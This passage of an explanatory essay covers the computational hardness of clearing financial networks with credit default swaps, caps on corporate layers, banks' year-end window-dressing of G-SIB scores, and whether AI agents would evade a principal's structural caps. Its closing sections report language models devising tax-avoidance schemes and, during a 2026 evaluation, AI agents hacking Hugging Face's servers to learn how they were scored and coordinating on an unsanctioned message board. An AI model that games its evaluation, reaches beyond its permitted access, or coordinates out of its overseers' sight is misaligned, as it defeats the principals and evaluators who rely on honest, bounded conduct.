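Schuldenzucker and colleagues used this idea to prove that two problems are NP-complete, meaning that they are NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. The first is deciding whether a given firm defaults in some consistent outcome. The second is deciding whether a network with bankruptcy costs has any consistent outcome. The second problem remains NP-complete even if the method only has to separate networks that have an exact solution from those that do not have even an approximate one.

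Without bankruptcy costs, a solution exists whenever the network meets some mild conditions. But the proof gives no practical way to find it, and finding even an approximate solution is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Listing which firms fail in some approximate solution, without giving the amounts, is just as hard.

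Each contract here is easy to understand on its own, and the difficulty appears only when someone puts them together. Compound options differ because even a single one can be hard to price.

### Which contracts cause the difficulty?

A principal could not spot the danger in the networks that Schuldenzucker and colleagues used for their proofs from a diagram of who owes whom, because the diagram is too simple. Money flows from a rich bank to a firm, then from the firm to a lender, and goes no further. No payments go round in a loop, and no firm buys a swap to sell the same protection to someone else. All these networks would satisfy a limit on the length of counterparty chains.

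The difficulty comes from the reference entities. They are not parties to the swaps, so such a diagram does not show them as links. The difficulty remains even if a government guarantees every payment one firm owes another, because a firm's income would still depend on which other firms were in default.

Not every swap causes trouble. Suppose Y owes a firm $10 million, and the firm holds a $10 million swap on Y. If Y pays 40%, the firm gets $4 million from Y and $6 million from the swap. The swap is covered, so the firm gets its $10 million however much Y pays, provided the swap's writer can pay. If the firm held $20 million of swaps, it would get $16 million when Y paid 40% and only $10 million when Y paid in full. Swaps beyond what the reference entity owes the holder are naked, as both X's and Y's swaps on each other were, and they give the holder a reason to prefer that the entity fail.

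Schuldenzucker and colleagues proved that the hardness depends on naked swaps. If every swap is covered, one firm's failure can never improve another's position. A simple method can then find the recovery rates. It starts by assuming that everyone pays in full, then recalculates repeatedly as the rates fall. For 100 firms and a precision of one percentage point, it needs at most 10,000 rounds, which a computer can do almost instantly.

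Naked swaps are also harmless for this purpose if they lie outside every loop of dependence. For example, a firm that buys a naked swap on an airline creates no difficulty if the airline's finances don't depend on that firm, directly or through others. A principal with a complete list of contracts could check for such loops quickly, even in a network whose outcome it could not calculate.

*Clearing Financial Networks with Derivatives* (Ioannidis, de Keijzer and Ventre, 2023) proves that approximate clearing stays PPAD-hard even if well-funded central bodies write every swap. If all the swaps are also covered, an algorithm can find the exact solution quickly.

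### How few swaps are enough?

A principal could also cap the number of swaps each firm holds. Čertík (2026), in *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps*, uses a simple kind of network to show how low the cap would have to be. Each core bank has no assets of its own, owes $1 to a common creditor and writes no swaps. It holds a limited number of $1 swaps on other core banks, all written by firms with enough money to pay. Two swaps on the same bank count as two toward the limit.

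The results also depend on how much error the principal will accept. With an error of 1/9, or about 11 percentage points, a bank could be listed as paying 50% when the clearing rules, applied to the other banks' listed rates, would have it pay anything from 39% to 61%. Čertík's limits on the number of swaps use a definition of error from Dohn and colleagues, which also requires that a bank whose assets exceed its debts by at least the permitted error be listed as paying exactly 100%. Otherwise a healthy bank could be listed as paying 95%, and every swap on it would appear to pay out.

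| Most swaps a core bank may hold | A fast method exists for errors of | PPAD-complete for errors of | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any size, including zero | none | none |
| 2 | 1/5 or more | less than 1/9 | 1/9 up to 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/4 or more | less than 1/7 | 1/7 up to 1/4 |
| 6 | more than 1/3 | 1/3 or less | none |
| 12 | more than 1/2 | 1/2 or less | none |

With one swap per bank, each bank depends on only one other, so a computer can easily follow the chain. If the chain closes into a loop, it is always consistent for every bank in the loop to pay half its debt, but other outcomes may be consistent too. Two banks that hold $1 swaps on each other have infinitely many. Even in this easy case, then, a principal can quickly find a possible outcome but may not learn which one will occur.

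Two swaps are enough to build a NAND gate, as W did. Errors weaken the signal as it passes from bank to bank, so Čertík adds chains of extra banks to restore it, which works for every error below 1/9. To guarantee an easy network by limiting swaps, a principal would have to limit every bank to one swap, including banks that its agent does not control.

Allowing larger errors helps much more if the definition omits the condition about clearly healthy banks. For networks with no limit on how many swaps a bank holds, Čertík shows that the problem without this condition is PPAD-hard for errors below about 0.253 and can be solved quickly for errors above about 0.283. Three years earlier, Ioannidis and colleagues had given the first explicit threshold for hardness, about 0.048. With the condition, the problem in these networks is hard for every error below 1.

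An answer that may be wrong by 28 percentage points is of limited use to a lender. Under the looser definition, no computation is needed at a tolerance of 50 points, because listing every doubtful bank as paying half its debts is always close enough. Even a small tolerance doesn't guarantee a useful answer, because the listed rates can nearly satisfy the clearing rules and still be far from any exact solution.

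### Are real networks easier?

These proofs, like those about compound options, concern worst cases, and the researchers designed their hard networks to behave like circuits. None of the papers shows that a real financial network is hard to clear. Real firms also buy most of their contracts for ordinary commercial reasons, so they have no particular reason to arrange them into NAND gates. The market for swaps on financial firms has also shrunk, from as much as $5 trillion in the years after the 2008 crisis to about $900 billion when Schuldenzucker and colleagues revised their paper in 2019.

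The difficulty also depends on the number of parties. For networks in which central bodies write all the swaps, Ioannidis and colleagues give an exact method whose running time grows exponentially, but only with the number of banks. The converted 13-company group, for example, involved 22 legal persons, and a laptop can handle the about 4.2 million ways to divide them into those that fail and those that survive. A cap on the number of parties could therefore help a principal here, if it counted everyone whose failure mattered and not just the entities in the group. But counting an outside holder such as a bank could mean counting its counterparties too, and then theirs.

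Real markets have the features that the proofs use. Schuldenzucker and colleagues cite research that reports loops are extremely common. They know of no study that measures the share of naked swaps, but there seems to be broad agreement that it is more than half, and a former New York insurance regulator put it at 80%. Some of these swaps are sensible hedges. For example, a firm might hold a swap on a company closely tied to one of its debtors and never gain from that company's failure.

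European stress tests have covered 123 and 144 banks, far too many to try every combination of failures. A test that allows for contagion between banks has to solve the clearing problem many thousands of times, once for each simulated shock. The versions in use treat the contracts as ordinary debts, which keeps the calculation fast but leaves out swaps on the banks.

On balance, the objection is a good reason to doubt that a typical agent's holdings would be too complex for a computer to analyze. It is a much weaker answer to the problem of several consistent outcomes, which can arise with only two firms and two swaps and which more computing power cannot remove.

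### A collapse on a public ledger

Before some recent failures, outsiders could read many of the contracts. Stream Finance was a cryptocurrency platform that offered 18% a year on deposits of dollar tokens, at a time when the largest crypto lender paid 4.8%. Depositors received a token called xUSD. Much of what Stream did with the money took place on blockchains, public ledgers where anyone can look up a loan or transfer.

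Omelchenko's *How Stream Finance's Collapse Exposed DeFi's Looping Yield Bubble* describes an analysis that a developer known as Schlag published on 28 October 2025. Stream used dollar tokens to obtain deUSD, a token issued by the platform Elixir. It then borrowed against the deUSD and used the loans to create more xUSD. Meanwhile, Elixir lent to Stream through a private pool with no other borrower and accepted xUSD as collateral. By Schlag's count, Stream had created about 14.5 million xUSD from the same $1.9 million.

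Every step was an ordinary loan, purchase or issue of tokens. An invented example shows why reading them one at a time could mislead. Two platforms have each issued 100 million tokens that they promise to redeem for $1. Each owns $10 million of outside assets and 90 million of the other's tokens, so each appears to have full backing. Then the first platform loses $5 million. Its tokens are now worth r₁ and the other's r₂, where

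r₁ = (5 + 90r₂) ÷ 100 and r₂ = (10 + 90r₁) ÷ 100.

The solution is about 74 and 76 cents. A loss equal to 5% of one platform's tokens cuts the value of both by about a quarter, because outsiders hold only 20 million of the 200 million tokens and bear the whole loss. Hemenway and Khanna prove a similar result for firms that own parts of one another. When the holdings form loops, the effect of a small change in one holding can grow roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest stake that outsiders own. A small error about a single holding can therefore cause a large error in estimating a firm's value.

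On 4 November Stream announced that an outside fund manager had lost about $93 million, and it stopped withdrawals. xUSD fell from $1.26 to $0.16 within about a day. The Defiant reported that analysts had traced an estimated $285 million of debts to lenders, including $190 million through Elixir and another firm, Telos, and had warned that there might be more. Elixir shut down deUSD on 6 November, according to Rekt's anonymous article *The Loop Contagion*.

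The public record helped some people. The investment firm Hyperithm announced on 28 October that it had withdrawn from xUSD and published its account addresses so others could check. Even so, Rekt reports that $2.6 million remained stuck in one of the firm's lending pools. Many other depositors had put their money with managers who moved it into xUSD without clearly telling them.

Experts who studied the same ledger also disagreed about how much collateral there was. Schlag thought the whole system probably had less than 10 cents of real collateral for each dollar. Another commentator counted $170 million behind $530 million of liabilities, or about 32 cents per dollar. The two estimates may not cover the same tokens, and deciding which tokens to count was part of the difficulty.

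The ledger did not record the $93 million loss itself. In a lawsuit filed on 8 December 2025, the company that had launched Stream alleged that a trader lost the money "in a variety of off-chain strategies", The Defiant reported. The company also accused the trader of using the money to cover personal losses, according to DL News. No court had tested these claims at the time of the reports, but if true, they would explain why nobody who studied the loans found the loss.

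None of the contracts in these accounts was a credit default swap, so with complete data, Eisenberg and Noe's method could probably have cleared Stream's debts in seconds. The case is therefore evidence about missing information, not hard computation. Stream's lenders needed to see the books of a trader with whom they had no contract, and a principal's power over its own agent's files would not cover such books either.

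## What happened when regulators capped or scored structure?

Several governments have capped the number of ownership layers in a corporate group, much as the principal did with the 13-company group. Bank regulators scored large banks partly on their contracts, and the banks responded by shrinking those contracts around the date when regulators measured them.

### Caps on corporate layers

India's *Companies (Restriction on number of layers) Rules, 2017* bar most companies from having more than two layers of subsidiaries, but one layer does not count if it consists of wholly owned subsidiaries. If every company in the 13-company group is wholly owned, the group has two layers but only one counts toward the limit, so it could add a third beneath the nine operating companies and still comply. It could also add any number of companies to its existing layers, because the rules limit only depth.

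The rules exempt banks, insurers, government companies and the more important finance companies. An Indian company may also buy a foreign company with more than two layers of subsidiaries if the law of the foreign company's country allows them. A group that wants a deeper structure therefore has some reason to buy one abroad.

Companies already over the limit could keep their extra layers, but they had to report them within 150 days and could not add more. A company that later removed an extra layer could not put it back. This gave a company with four layers a reason to keep one it no longer needed, in case it wanted that layer later.

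The penalties are small. A company can be fined up to 10,000 rupees, plus up to 1,000 rupees for each further day, so a year-long breach costs it at most 374,000 rupees, or a few thousand dollars. Each responsible officer can face the same fine. For a large group, paying the fines would probably cost less than restructuring, though few directors would want to commit a continuing offence.

The reporting form requires each subsidiary's name, registration number and holding company, and the percentage of shares held. A director must declare that the information is complete. The form has no field for swaps, options or guarantees, so a director could truthfully make that declaration even if the group had hundreds of these contracts.

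Some contracts can still create a layer. Under India's Companies Act of 2013, a company is a subsidiary of any company that controls who sits on its board, even one that doesn't own most of its shares. A management agreement that gave this power would therefore create a layer, but a total return swap would not.

#### Pyramids in the United States and Israel

Lawmakers have often capped layers to limit control rather than to make groups easier to understand. In a pyramid, an investor owns just over half of a company, which owns just over half of another, and so on. The investor controls the fourth company but has a claim on only about 6% of its profits (0.5⁴).

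In the 1920s, American gas and electricity companies belonged to large pyramids of holding companies. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 broke up many of these pyramids. Its "great-grandfather clause" generally allowed a utility to have a parent and a grandparent holding company, but no holding company above those.

The Act also restricted contracts. Holding companies had taken money out of their utilities through loans and overpriced services, so Congress barred them from borrowing from the utilities and tightly limited what they could sell to the utilities. The SEC could treat a firm as a holding company if it had a controlling influence over a utility, even if it owned few shares. Congress evidently did not think a cap on layers would be enough. It repealed the Act in 2005.

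Kandel, Kosenko, Morck and Yafeh found in their history of American business groups that pyramids had largely disappeared by 1950. They link the decline to the 1935 Act, but also to taxes on dividends between companies and several other reforms, so the cap's effect is hard to isolate.

A 2013 Israeli law limits pyramids to two layers of companies with publicly held shares or bonds. Existing groups had about six years to comply. Because only these companies count toward the limit, a group can remove a layer by buying out a middle company's public investors. This may serve the law's purpose, since the group then controls less of other people's money, but it leaves just as many companies to understand.

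A fall in the number of layers doesn't show whether contracts replaced them. Researchers would have to compare a group's contracts with its former subsidiaries, before and after the cap. The American history covers ownership, so it can't show whether any groups replaced layers with contracts.

### Fewer bank entities, but not necessarily simpler banks

After the financial crisis, American regulators required large banks to prepare "living wills", plans for closing a failed bank in an orderly way, and pressed them to simplify their legal structures. Linda Goldberg and April Meehl found that large American bank holding companies generally reduced their number of legal entities between 2007 and 2017. But the range of industries those entities covered changed more than it shrank, and the largest banks still operated through entities in many countries.

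It isn't clear how much of the fall the living wills caused. Banks sold businesses and absorbed failed rivals in those years, which also changed their entity counts. Some of the closed entities may have been empty shells, so the fall is weak evidence of how much easier the banks became to understand.

#### Looking at the shape of the ownership tree

Flood, Kenett, Lumsdaine and Simon proposed a better way to measure bank structures, using the ownership graph, in which points represent entities and lines represent ownership. They label each entity, for example by its country or type of licence, and merge entities with the same label to form a "quotient" of the graph. They reason that officials winding up a bank can often deal with similar entities together, but that links between entities under different laws or regulators are more likely to cause trouble.

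Suppose, as a simple version, that each company in the 13-company group is labeled by its line of business, and the top company has its own label. The property company and its three building companies merge into one point, the transport companies into another, and the lending companies into a third. Together with the top company, this leaves four points joined by three lines.

Now suppose the agent mixes the businesses so that the property, transport and lending companies each own one building company, one transport business and one lender. The group still has 13 entities and a depth of 2, but the merged graph now has six lines, because each type of business has an ownership link to the other two. The metric detects a real difference that both caps would miss.

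It would not detect the conversion to contracts. The converted group has four companies and three ownership links, so its merged graph is identical to that of the tidy 13-company group. The 27 contracts appear only if someone adds them to the graph and decides how to label them.

Flood and colleagues proposed these metrics as research tools, and no bank was rewarded for lowering them. Goodhart's law suggests that the metrics would become less reliable if regulators or principals rewarded low scores. A bank might, for example, move a business under a different parent to remove a line from the graph, even if that made the business harder to run.

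### A score that includes contracts

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is one whose failure could damage the world's financial system. These banks must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, which regulators phased in between 2016 and 2019. The size of the surcharge depends on a score designed by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation.

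The G-SIB score combines 13 indicators in five categories, each worth 20%: size, links to other financial firms, cross-border activity, complexity, and how hard it would be to replace the bank's services (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024, *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*). None of the indicators counts subsidiaries or ownership layers.

The complexity category has three indicators, each worth 6.67% of the total score. The first is the notional amount, or face value, of the bank's over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties negotiate directly instead of trading on an exchange. The second is the bank's Level 3 assets, which it values largely by its own estimates because they lack good market prices. The third is the securities that the bank holds for trading or might sell.

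Scoring notional amounts captures new swaps that ordinary accounts record at close to zero. But the notional is a crude measure of risk. If a bank signs a €100 million interest-rate swap with one customer and the exact opposite swap with another, it has €200 million of notional and almost no exposure to interest rates, although either customer could still default. The notional is also a poor measure of difficulty, because an option with 50 layers can have the same notional as an option with one.

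#### How a small cut can save billions

For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of about 75 of the world's largest banks. They express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, and then take a weighted average:

score = Σ weight × 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ sample's total)

The score places the bank in a bucket, which determines its surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

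| Score in basis points | Surcharge |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Suppose a bank expects a score of 233 and has €30 trillion of the sample's €600 trillion in notional derivatives. With a weight of 6.67%, this 5% share (500 basis points) contributes about 33 points to the score.

The bank then cuts its notional by a fifth, to €24 trillion, just before the reporting date. The sample's total falls to €594 trillion, and the bank's derivatives now contribute about 27 points. Its score falls to about 227, which puts the bank in the lowest bucket and reduces its surcharge from 1.5% to 1%. If it has €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €2 billion less capital. It can rebuild its derivatives in January.

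A bank with an expected score of 280 would gain nothing from the same cut, because it would stay in the same bucket. A sharp threshold is also why Chewco's small side agreement had such a large effect on Enron's accounts.

Each bank's score depends on its share of the total, so when one bank cuts back, the scores of banks that have changed nothing rise slightly. If every bank cut its derivatives by a fifth, no score would change, and each bank would have given up business without gaining anything. If only one bank refused to cut, its score would rise.

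### What banks did at year-end

Window-dressing is a temporary reduction in a bank's activity before a reporting date, which makes the bank look safer or less important than it is. Under the rules that Naylor and colleagues studied, most G-SIB indicators used figures from only the last day of the bank's financial year, and every bank knew that date in advance.

Earlier research had found that activity fell at year-end. Naylor and colleagues cite a study by Garcia and colleagues, who compared European banks' year-end scores with what they would have been at neighbouring quarter-ends. They estimated that the year-end falls lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three of these banks avoided being classed as G-SIBs.

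This doesn't prove that the banks were trying to lower their scores. Customers may trade less around the holidays. Bank levies, stress tests and several other rules also use year-end figures, so a bank could have had other reasons to shrink its balance sheet.

#### Comparing banks near and far from a threshold

Naylor and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing banks with different incentives. They used confidential quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022. In June 2022 these banks held derivatives with a notional value of €618 trillion, more than 97% of the world total.

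For each bank, they compared the amount at the end of the fourth quarter (Q4) with the amounts one quarter earlier (Q3) and one quarter later (Q1):

window-dressing = 100 × [(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] ÷ [0.5 × (Q3 + Q1)]

A bank with €100 billion in September, €90 billion in December and €100 billion in March scores 20%. This is twice the actual fall of 10%, because the formula adds the drop before year-end to the rise after it.

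They then estimated how close each bank expected its score to be to the edge of a bucket, based on its previous score adjusted for growth and exchange rates. A bank close to an edge had much more to gain from a small cut in its score. For American banks, they used the thresholds in the Federal Reserve's own version of the score, which is usually stricter.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups' behaviour changed after the surcharge began in 2016. Suppose, with invented numbers, that banks near a threshold cut their derivatives at year-end by 4% before the surcharge and 12% after it, while banks far from a threshold went from 4% to 6%. The first group's cuts grew by 8 percentage points and the second group's by 2. They would attribute the 6-point difference to the surcharge, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

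Before the surcharge, banks near a threshold had behaved broadly like the others. Afterwards, they reduced their notional derivatives significantly more. Naylor and colleagues estimate that the G-SIB rules caused year-end reductions of about €30 trillion, roughly 5% of the world total and about half of the fall they observed. The size is striking because notional derivatives make up only one-fifteenth of the score.

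Also consistent with this, banks that expected to be just below a threshold made the sharpest cuts, and many ended up with some margin below it. Banks just above a threshold cut less, perhaps because they expected supervisors to use their discretion to keep them in the higher bucket anyway.

Some banks faced a domestic surcharge higher than their G-SIB surcharge. Only the higher of the two applies, so a lower G-SIB score would not have reduced their capital requirement. On average, these banks cut less at year-end than the others did. Holidays alone would not explain this difference, since all the banks had the same year-end, but the two groups may also have had different kinds of customers.

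#### Did banks move their business somewhere else?

The €30 trillion estimate shows that banks changed the timing of their contracts, but not that they replaced those contracts with others that the score didn't count, or that their risk fell by a similar proportion. A bank can reduce its notional by cancelling pairs of swaps that offset each other, which barely affects its risk. If it leaves them cancelled, its holdings do become simpler.

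More direct evidence of selective cuts comes from the market for repos, which are short-term loans in which the borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back. Bassi and colleagues, whose work Naylor and colleagues describe, examined individual transactions. They found that in the last four days of the year, G-SIBs near a threshold cut the repos that raised their scores by appearing on their balance sheets, but maintained the repos that did not appear there. G-SIBs further from a threshold maintained both.

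This is close to what a principal should expect from an agent under a structural limit. The agent reduces what counts toward the limit and continues the rest. But the study covered only six banks, three in each group, and only the period after the rules began, so the pattern could reflect some other difference between the groups. Naylor and colleagues also found a link between the G-SIB rules and year-end cuts in repos, but it was less robust than their result for derivatives.

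### The industry's objection

In March 2024 the committee published the working paper by Naylor and colleagues alongside a proposal to change how banks report. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three associations of banks and other financial firms, replied in their *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024) that the proposal did not rest on robust evidence of window-dressing. They said their comments aimed instead to improve the quality of data over the financial year.

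The objection has some force against the older studies, which mostly compared G-SIBs with smaller banks that had different businesses and rules. It is less persuasive against the 2024 paper, because an ordinary holiday slowdown should affect banks whether or not they are near a threshold, and it would not have become stronger near the thresholds just after the surcharge began.

Some doubts remain about the result. Outsiders cannot easily check it because the committee collected the data in confidence. Naylor, Corrias and Welz work for central banks and for the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, while the associations represent firms that pay the surcharge. Even by the paper's estimate, something other than the G-SIB score explains half of the year-end fall.

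The score may also have had the effect that regulators wanted. BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024) reports that a separate committee study found G-SIBs' role had shrunk in every category of systemic importance. The study concluded that G-SIBs "appear to have adjusted their balance sheets" after the rules came in. Some of this reduction may be lasting, but if the study relied on the same year-end reports as the score, window-dressing would have exaggerated it.

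### Measuring the whole year

To discourage temporary cuts, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year for ten of the 13 indicators. The other three, which cover payments, underwriting and trading volume, already use full-year totals. The committee considered averaging quarter-end, month-end or daily figures, and preferred daily ones.

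The bank that cuts its notional derivatives from €30 trillion to €24 trillion for four days at a time illustrates the reason. The table shows what the bank would report under each method, in trillions of euros.

| When the bank makes the cut | Year-end figure | Quarter-end average | Month-end average | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December only | 24 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.9 |
| End of every quarter | 24 | 24 | 28 | 29.7 |
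| End of every month | 24 | 24 | 24 | 29.2 |

With quarter-end or month-end averages, the bank can still report €24 trillion by repeating the cut before every measurement, but this costs it more because it gives up business more often. With daily averages, even 12 cuts a year lower the reported figure by less than 3%. To report €24 trillion, the bank would have to hold about that much on average over the year.

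Experience with another rule, the leverage ratio, suggests that averaging works in practice. The ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, without adjusting them for risk. European Union banks could calculate it from quarter-end positions, while some other jurisdictions required daily averages. Aldasoro and colleagues, whom Naylor and colleagues also cite, found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere did. In 2019 the committee told banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions as well as quarter-end figures.

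Banks would calculate the daily averages themselves and still report only once a year, but they would need daily figures for items such as Level 3 assets, which are hard to value that often. The committee considered allowing less frequent averages for difficult items and for less important banks, but recognised that this could encourage banks to window-dress the indicators that were averaged less often.

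Banks with total exposures above €200 billion have to publish their 13 indicators, even if they are outside the main sample. Under the 2024 proposal, the committee also expected to keep using exposures at the previous year-end to decide which banks were above that threshold. A bank with €205 billion of exposures could therefore still avoid publishing its indicators by making a small cut in time for year-end.

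#### The final amendments

The Basel Committee had proposed to start using averages from 1 January 2027, with the assessment for the end of 2026. It said the results it published in 2025 still relied on figures from the end of the 2024 financial year.

On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window-dressing, about eight years after it had called the practice "unacceptable". The same day, it opened a consultation on the wider method for scoring G-SIBs. According to Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, raising the reporting threshold to €350 billion could spare 24 banks from reporting and would cut the additional pool by 60%. The system would be cheaper to run, but regulators and investors would have less information about banks just below the new threshold.

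The effect on the largest American banks depends mainly on the Federal Reserve, because its own method usually sets their surcharge. The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise a new surcharge framework at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

A principal could copy the daily average with little effort, because software can record an agent's contracts every day. This would catch an agent that cancelled 20 swaps the night before an inspection and signed them again the next morning. It would not catch an agent that permanently replaced those swaps with guarantees the score left out, because the daily record would show the same lasting fall in swaps as if the agent had reduced its risk.

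## Would an AI agent shift complexity into contracts without being told to?

No AI agent is on record as having restructured its holdings to meet a cap on entities or layers. The closest case is the banks that trimmed their derivatives near a surcharge threshold, though people ran those banks. The available evidence shows fairly clearly that AI agents could find suitable contracts, but there is much less evidence on whether they would choose them when a principal had asked only for fewer companies.

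### Finding a way round a rule

OpenAI's o1-preview has devised an apparently new scheme that uses derivatives to get round a tax rule. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) gave two models the facts, goals and legal texts behind 36 known American tax strategies and asked them to devise a strategy for each. A tax-law expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's strategies fully worked, as did seven from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

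It combines a common trust fund, which pools several participants' money, with a straddle, a pair of positions in which one side gains what the other loses. Suppose one side gains $100, the other loses $100, and the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund. The fund closes the losing side first, and the taxpayer takes $90 of the loss. The other participants then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning side, and the taxpayer takes only $10 of the gain. The fund has made nothing, but the taxpayer reports a net loss of $80. Once the fund exists, none of these steps requires another entity.

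The prompt helped the models a lot by asking for a strategy and supplying the relevant law. The models are also old. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

Early tests on finding flaws in legislation gave lower scores. In *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers made puzzles by planting serious flaws in real statutes, such as a definition narrowed so that it no longer covered conduct the law should forbid. Each puzzle had only one correct answer. The best of six models, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10%, with a margin of error larger than the score.

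By October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts had used language models to find real flaws in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded (*Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, 2026). The German constitution requires each government regulation to cite the statute that authorises it, and any provision the cited statute does not cover is void. One of their examples is a rule, added to the Occupational Diseases Regulation in July 2026, that makes certain documents confidential. These results are not directly comparable with the 10% score, because finding any flaw is easier than finding a particular one. Schneier, a security writer who discussed AI "hacking" of legal systems in 2021, considers the work early but expects more of it (*AIs Hacking the Law*, 2026).

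Search programs can also combine companies with contracts. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) modelled an American company that owned a patent and could create subsidiaries, license the patent within the group or transfer it to another group company. The program searched for the structure with the highest profit after tax and incorporation costs. Its most profitable structures relied on two Dutch tax provisions and reproduced a known scheme, the "Dutch sandwich", which exploits the Netherlands' treatment of low-tax places such as Bermuda. A cap on entities would stop the program from creating subsidiaries but would still let it license or transfer the patent.

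An agent needs far less ingenuity than this to get around a cap of four companies. Textbooks explain total return swaps, options and management agreements, and the cap is one sentence long. The shop that Luna runs in San Francisco suggests that AI agents can also handle everyday business to some extent. There is therefore little reason to expect a cap to work because agents lack the ability to get around it.

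### Tax schemes and audit scores that evolved together

The experiment that comes closest to testing a capped agent is ten years old and used no language model. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, wanted to predict how tax evaders would respond when auditors changed what they looked for. For example, after American auditors learned to detect a tax shelter called BOSS, a variant called Son of BOSS replaced it. Some evaders also hid behind structures with up to 100 tiers and 100,000 partners.

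In the experiment, Mr Jones owns 99% of two partnerships, JonesCo and FamilyTrust. JonesCo owns 99% of a third partnership, NewCo, which owns a hotel worth $200. Jones's share of the hotel is worth $198, and its "basis" (roughly, its cost for tax purposes) is $119. If NewCo sells the hotel to Mr Brown, Jones owes tax on a gain of $79.

A known scheme called iBOB avoids this tax. FamilyTrust first buys JonesCo's share of NewCo and pays with a promissory note, a written promise to pay $198 later. Jones controls both sides of the deal, and FamilyTrust does not intend to pay. The purchase still lets FamilyTrust raise its basis in the hotel to $198, so Jones has no taxable gain when NewCo sells.

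#### What the program searched

Hemberg and colleagues' program, STEALTH, searched for sequences of exchanges among Jones, Brown and the three partnerships. Each exchange specified two parties and what each handed over: cash, the hotel, a promissory note or similar promise of payment, or a partnership share. The program could not create new partnerships, so it could only find deals between existing entities.

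An audit score sheet assigned points to suspicious kinds of event. The points had to add up to 1, because real auditors have limited resources. A scheme's audit score was the total of the points for the events it contained, and STEALTH ranked schemes by their fitness:

fitness = deductible loss × (1 − audit score)

For example, a scheme with a loss of $100 and an audit score of 0.6 has a fitness of 40. A scheme with a loss of $60 and nothing on the score sheet has a fitness of 60, so it ranks higher despite its smaller loss.

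The score sheets evolved too, and STEALTH rewarded them for the opposite result. In each generation it kept the better schemes and sheets, combined them, made random changes and tested them against each other. Hemberg and colleagues ran this process 100 times for 100 generations each, with 100 schemes and 100 sheets.

#### What emerged

In the first experiment, the sheets could assign points to three events: an exchange of the hotel for a note, a deal between a partnership and its owner, and a deal between a partnership and its owner's owner. iBOB involves none of these, because FamilyTrust uses the note to buy a partnership share rather than the hotel, and FamilyTrust and JonesCo are sister partnerships.

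The early schemes mostly removed the gain through suspicious exchanges, most commonly by swapping the hotel for a note. The sheets evolved to penalise these exchanges. In 34% of the runs, iBOB then appeared and quickly took over the population. In the others, the schemes either got stuck or kept alternating with the sheets, though Hemberg and colleagues expected most runs to reach iBOB eventually.

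When the researchers added a fourth event that covered iBOB, the schemes never escaped detection. The researchers then required every sheet to give zero points to one of the four events, so that auditors always ignored one. Schemes and sheets now kept adapting to each other without settling. A scheme that exploited the ignored event spread quickly, and the sheets took longer to adapt.

In another version, two more partnerships stood between NewCo and the hotel. STEALTH found a form of iBOB in which FamilyTrust bought into the partnership that directly owned the hotel. It never produced the form in which FamilyTrust bought a share higher up the chain, which saves no tax. The extra depth was of no use by itself, and the program kept only deals that saved tax.

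A cap on entities is most like the score sheet in the first experiment because both cover a few visible features and leave out the deals that matter. STEALTH produced its results by selecting for a high loss and a low audit score, without representing any wish to deceive.

The comparison is limited because Hemberg and colleagues used a very simplified version of tax law, chose the parties and assets so that iBOB could be found, and rewarded schemes directly for a low audit score. A principal who trains an agent on its entity count would create similar pressure, but one who only sets a cap creates less, because the agent gains nothing by going below it. Bhattacharya's MIT thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, returned to iBOB with methods that include language processing.

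### Who would sign the contracts?

An agent also needs counterparties. To convert the 13-company group, it would have to find outside holders for nine companies and persuade them that the group could pay what it owed under the swaps. A bank would check the group's finances and probably demand collateral, as Archegos's banks did. An agent with only an email account and a company card would make little progress.

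Leases, guarantees and service agreements are much easier to arrange than companies, and an AI agent can already bind its principal to them. To replace companies with contracts, an agent would need largely the same authority that it needs for ordinary business. A principal can restrict that authority, but then the agent can do less of its job.

### Do agents pursue the score or its purpose?

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *It Can Kill Us All, So We Will Build It* (Krishnamurthi, 2026) describes agents that faced very difficult tasks and decided to cheat by hacking the company that created the tests.

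METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

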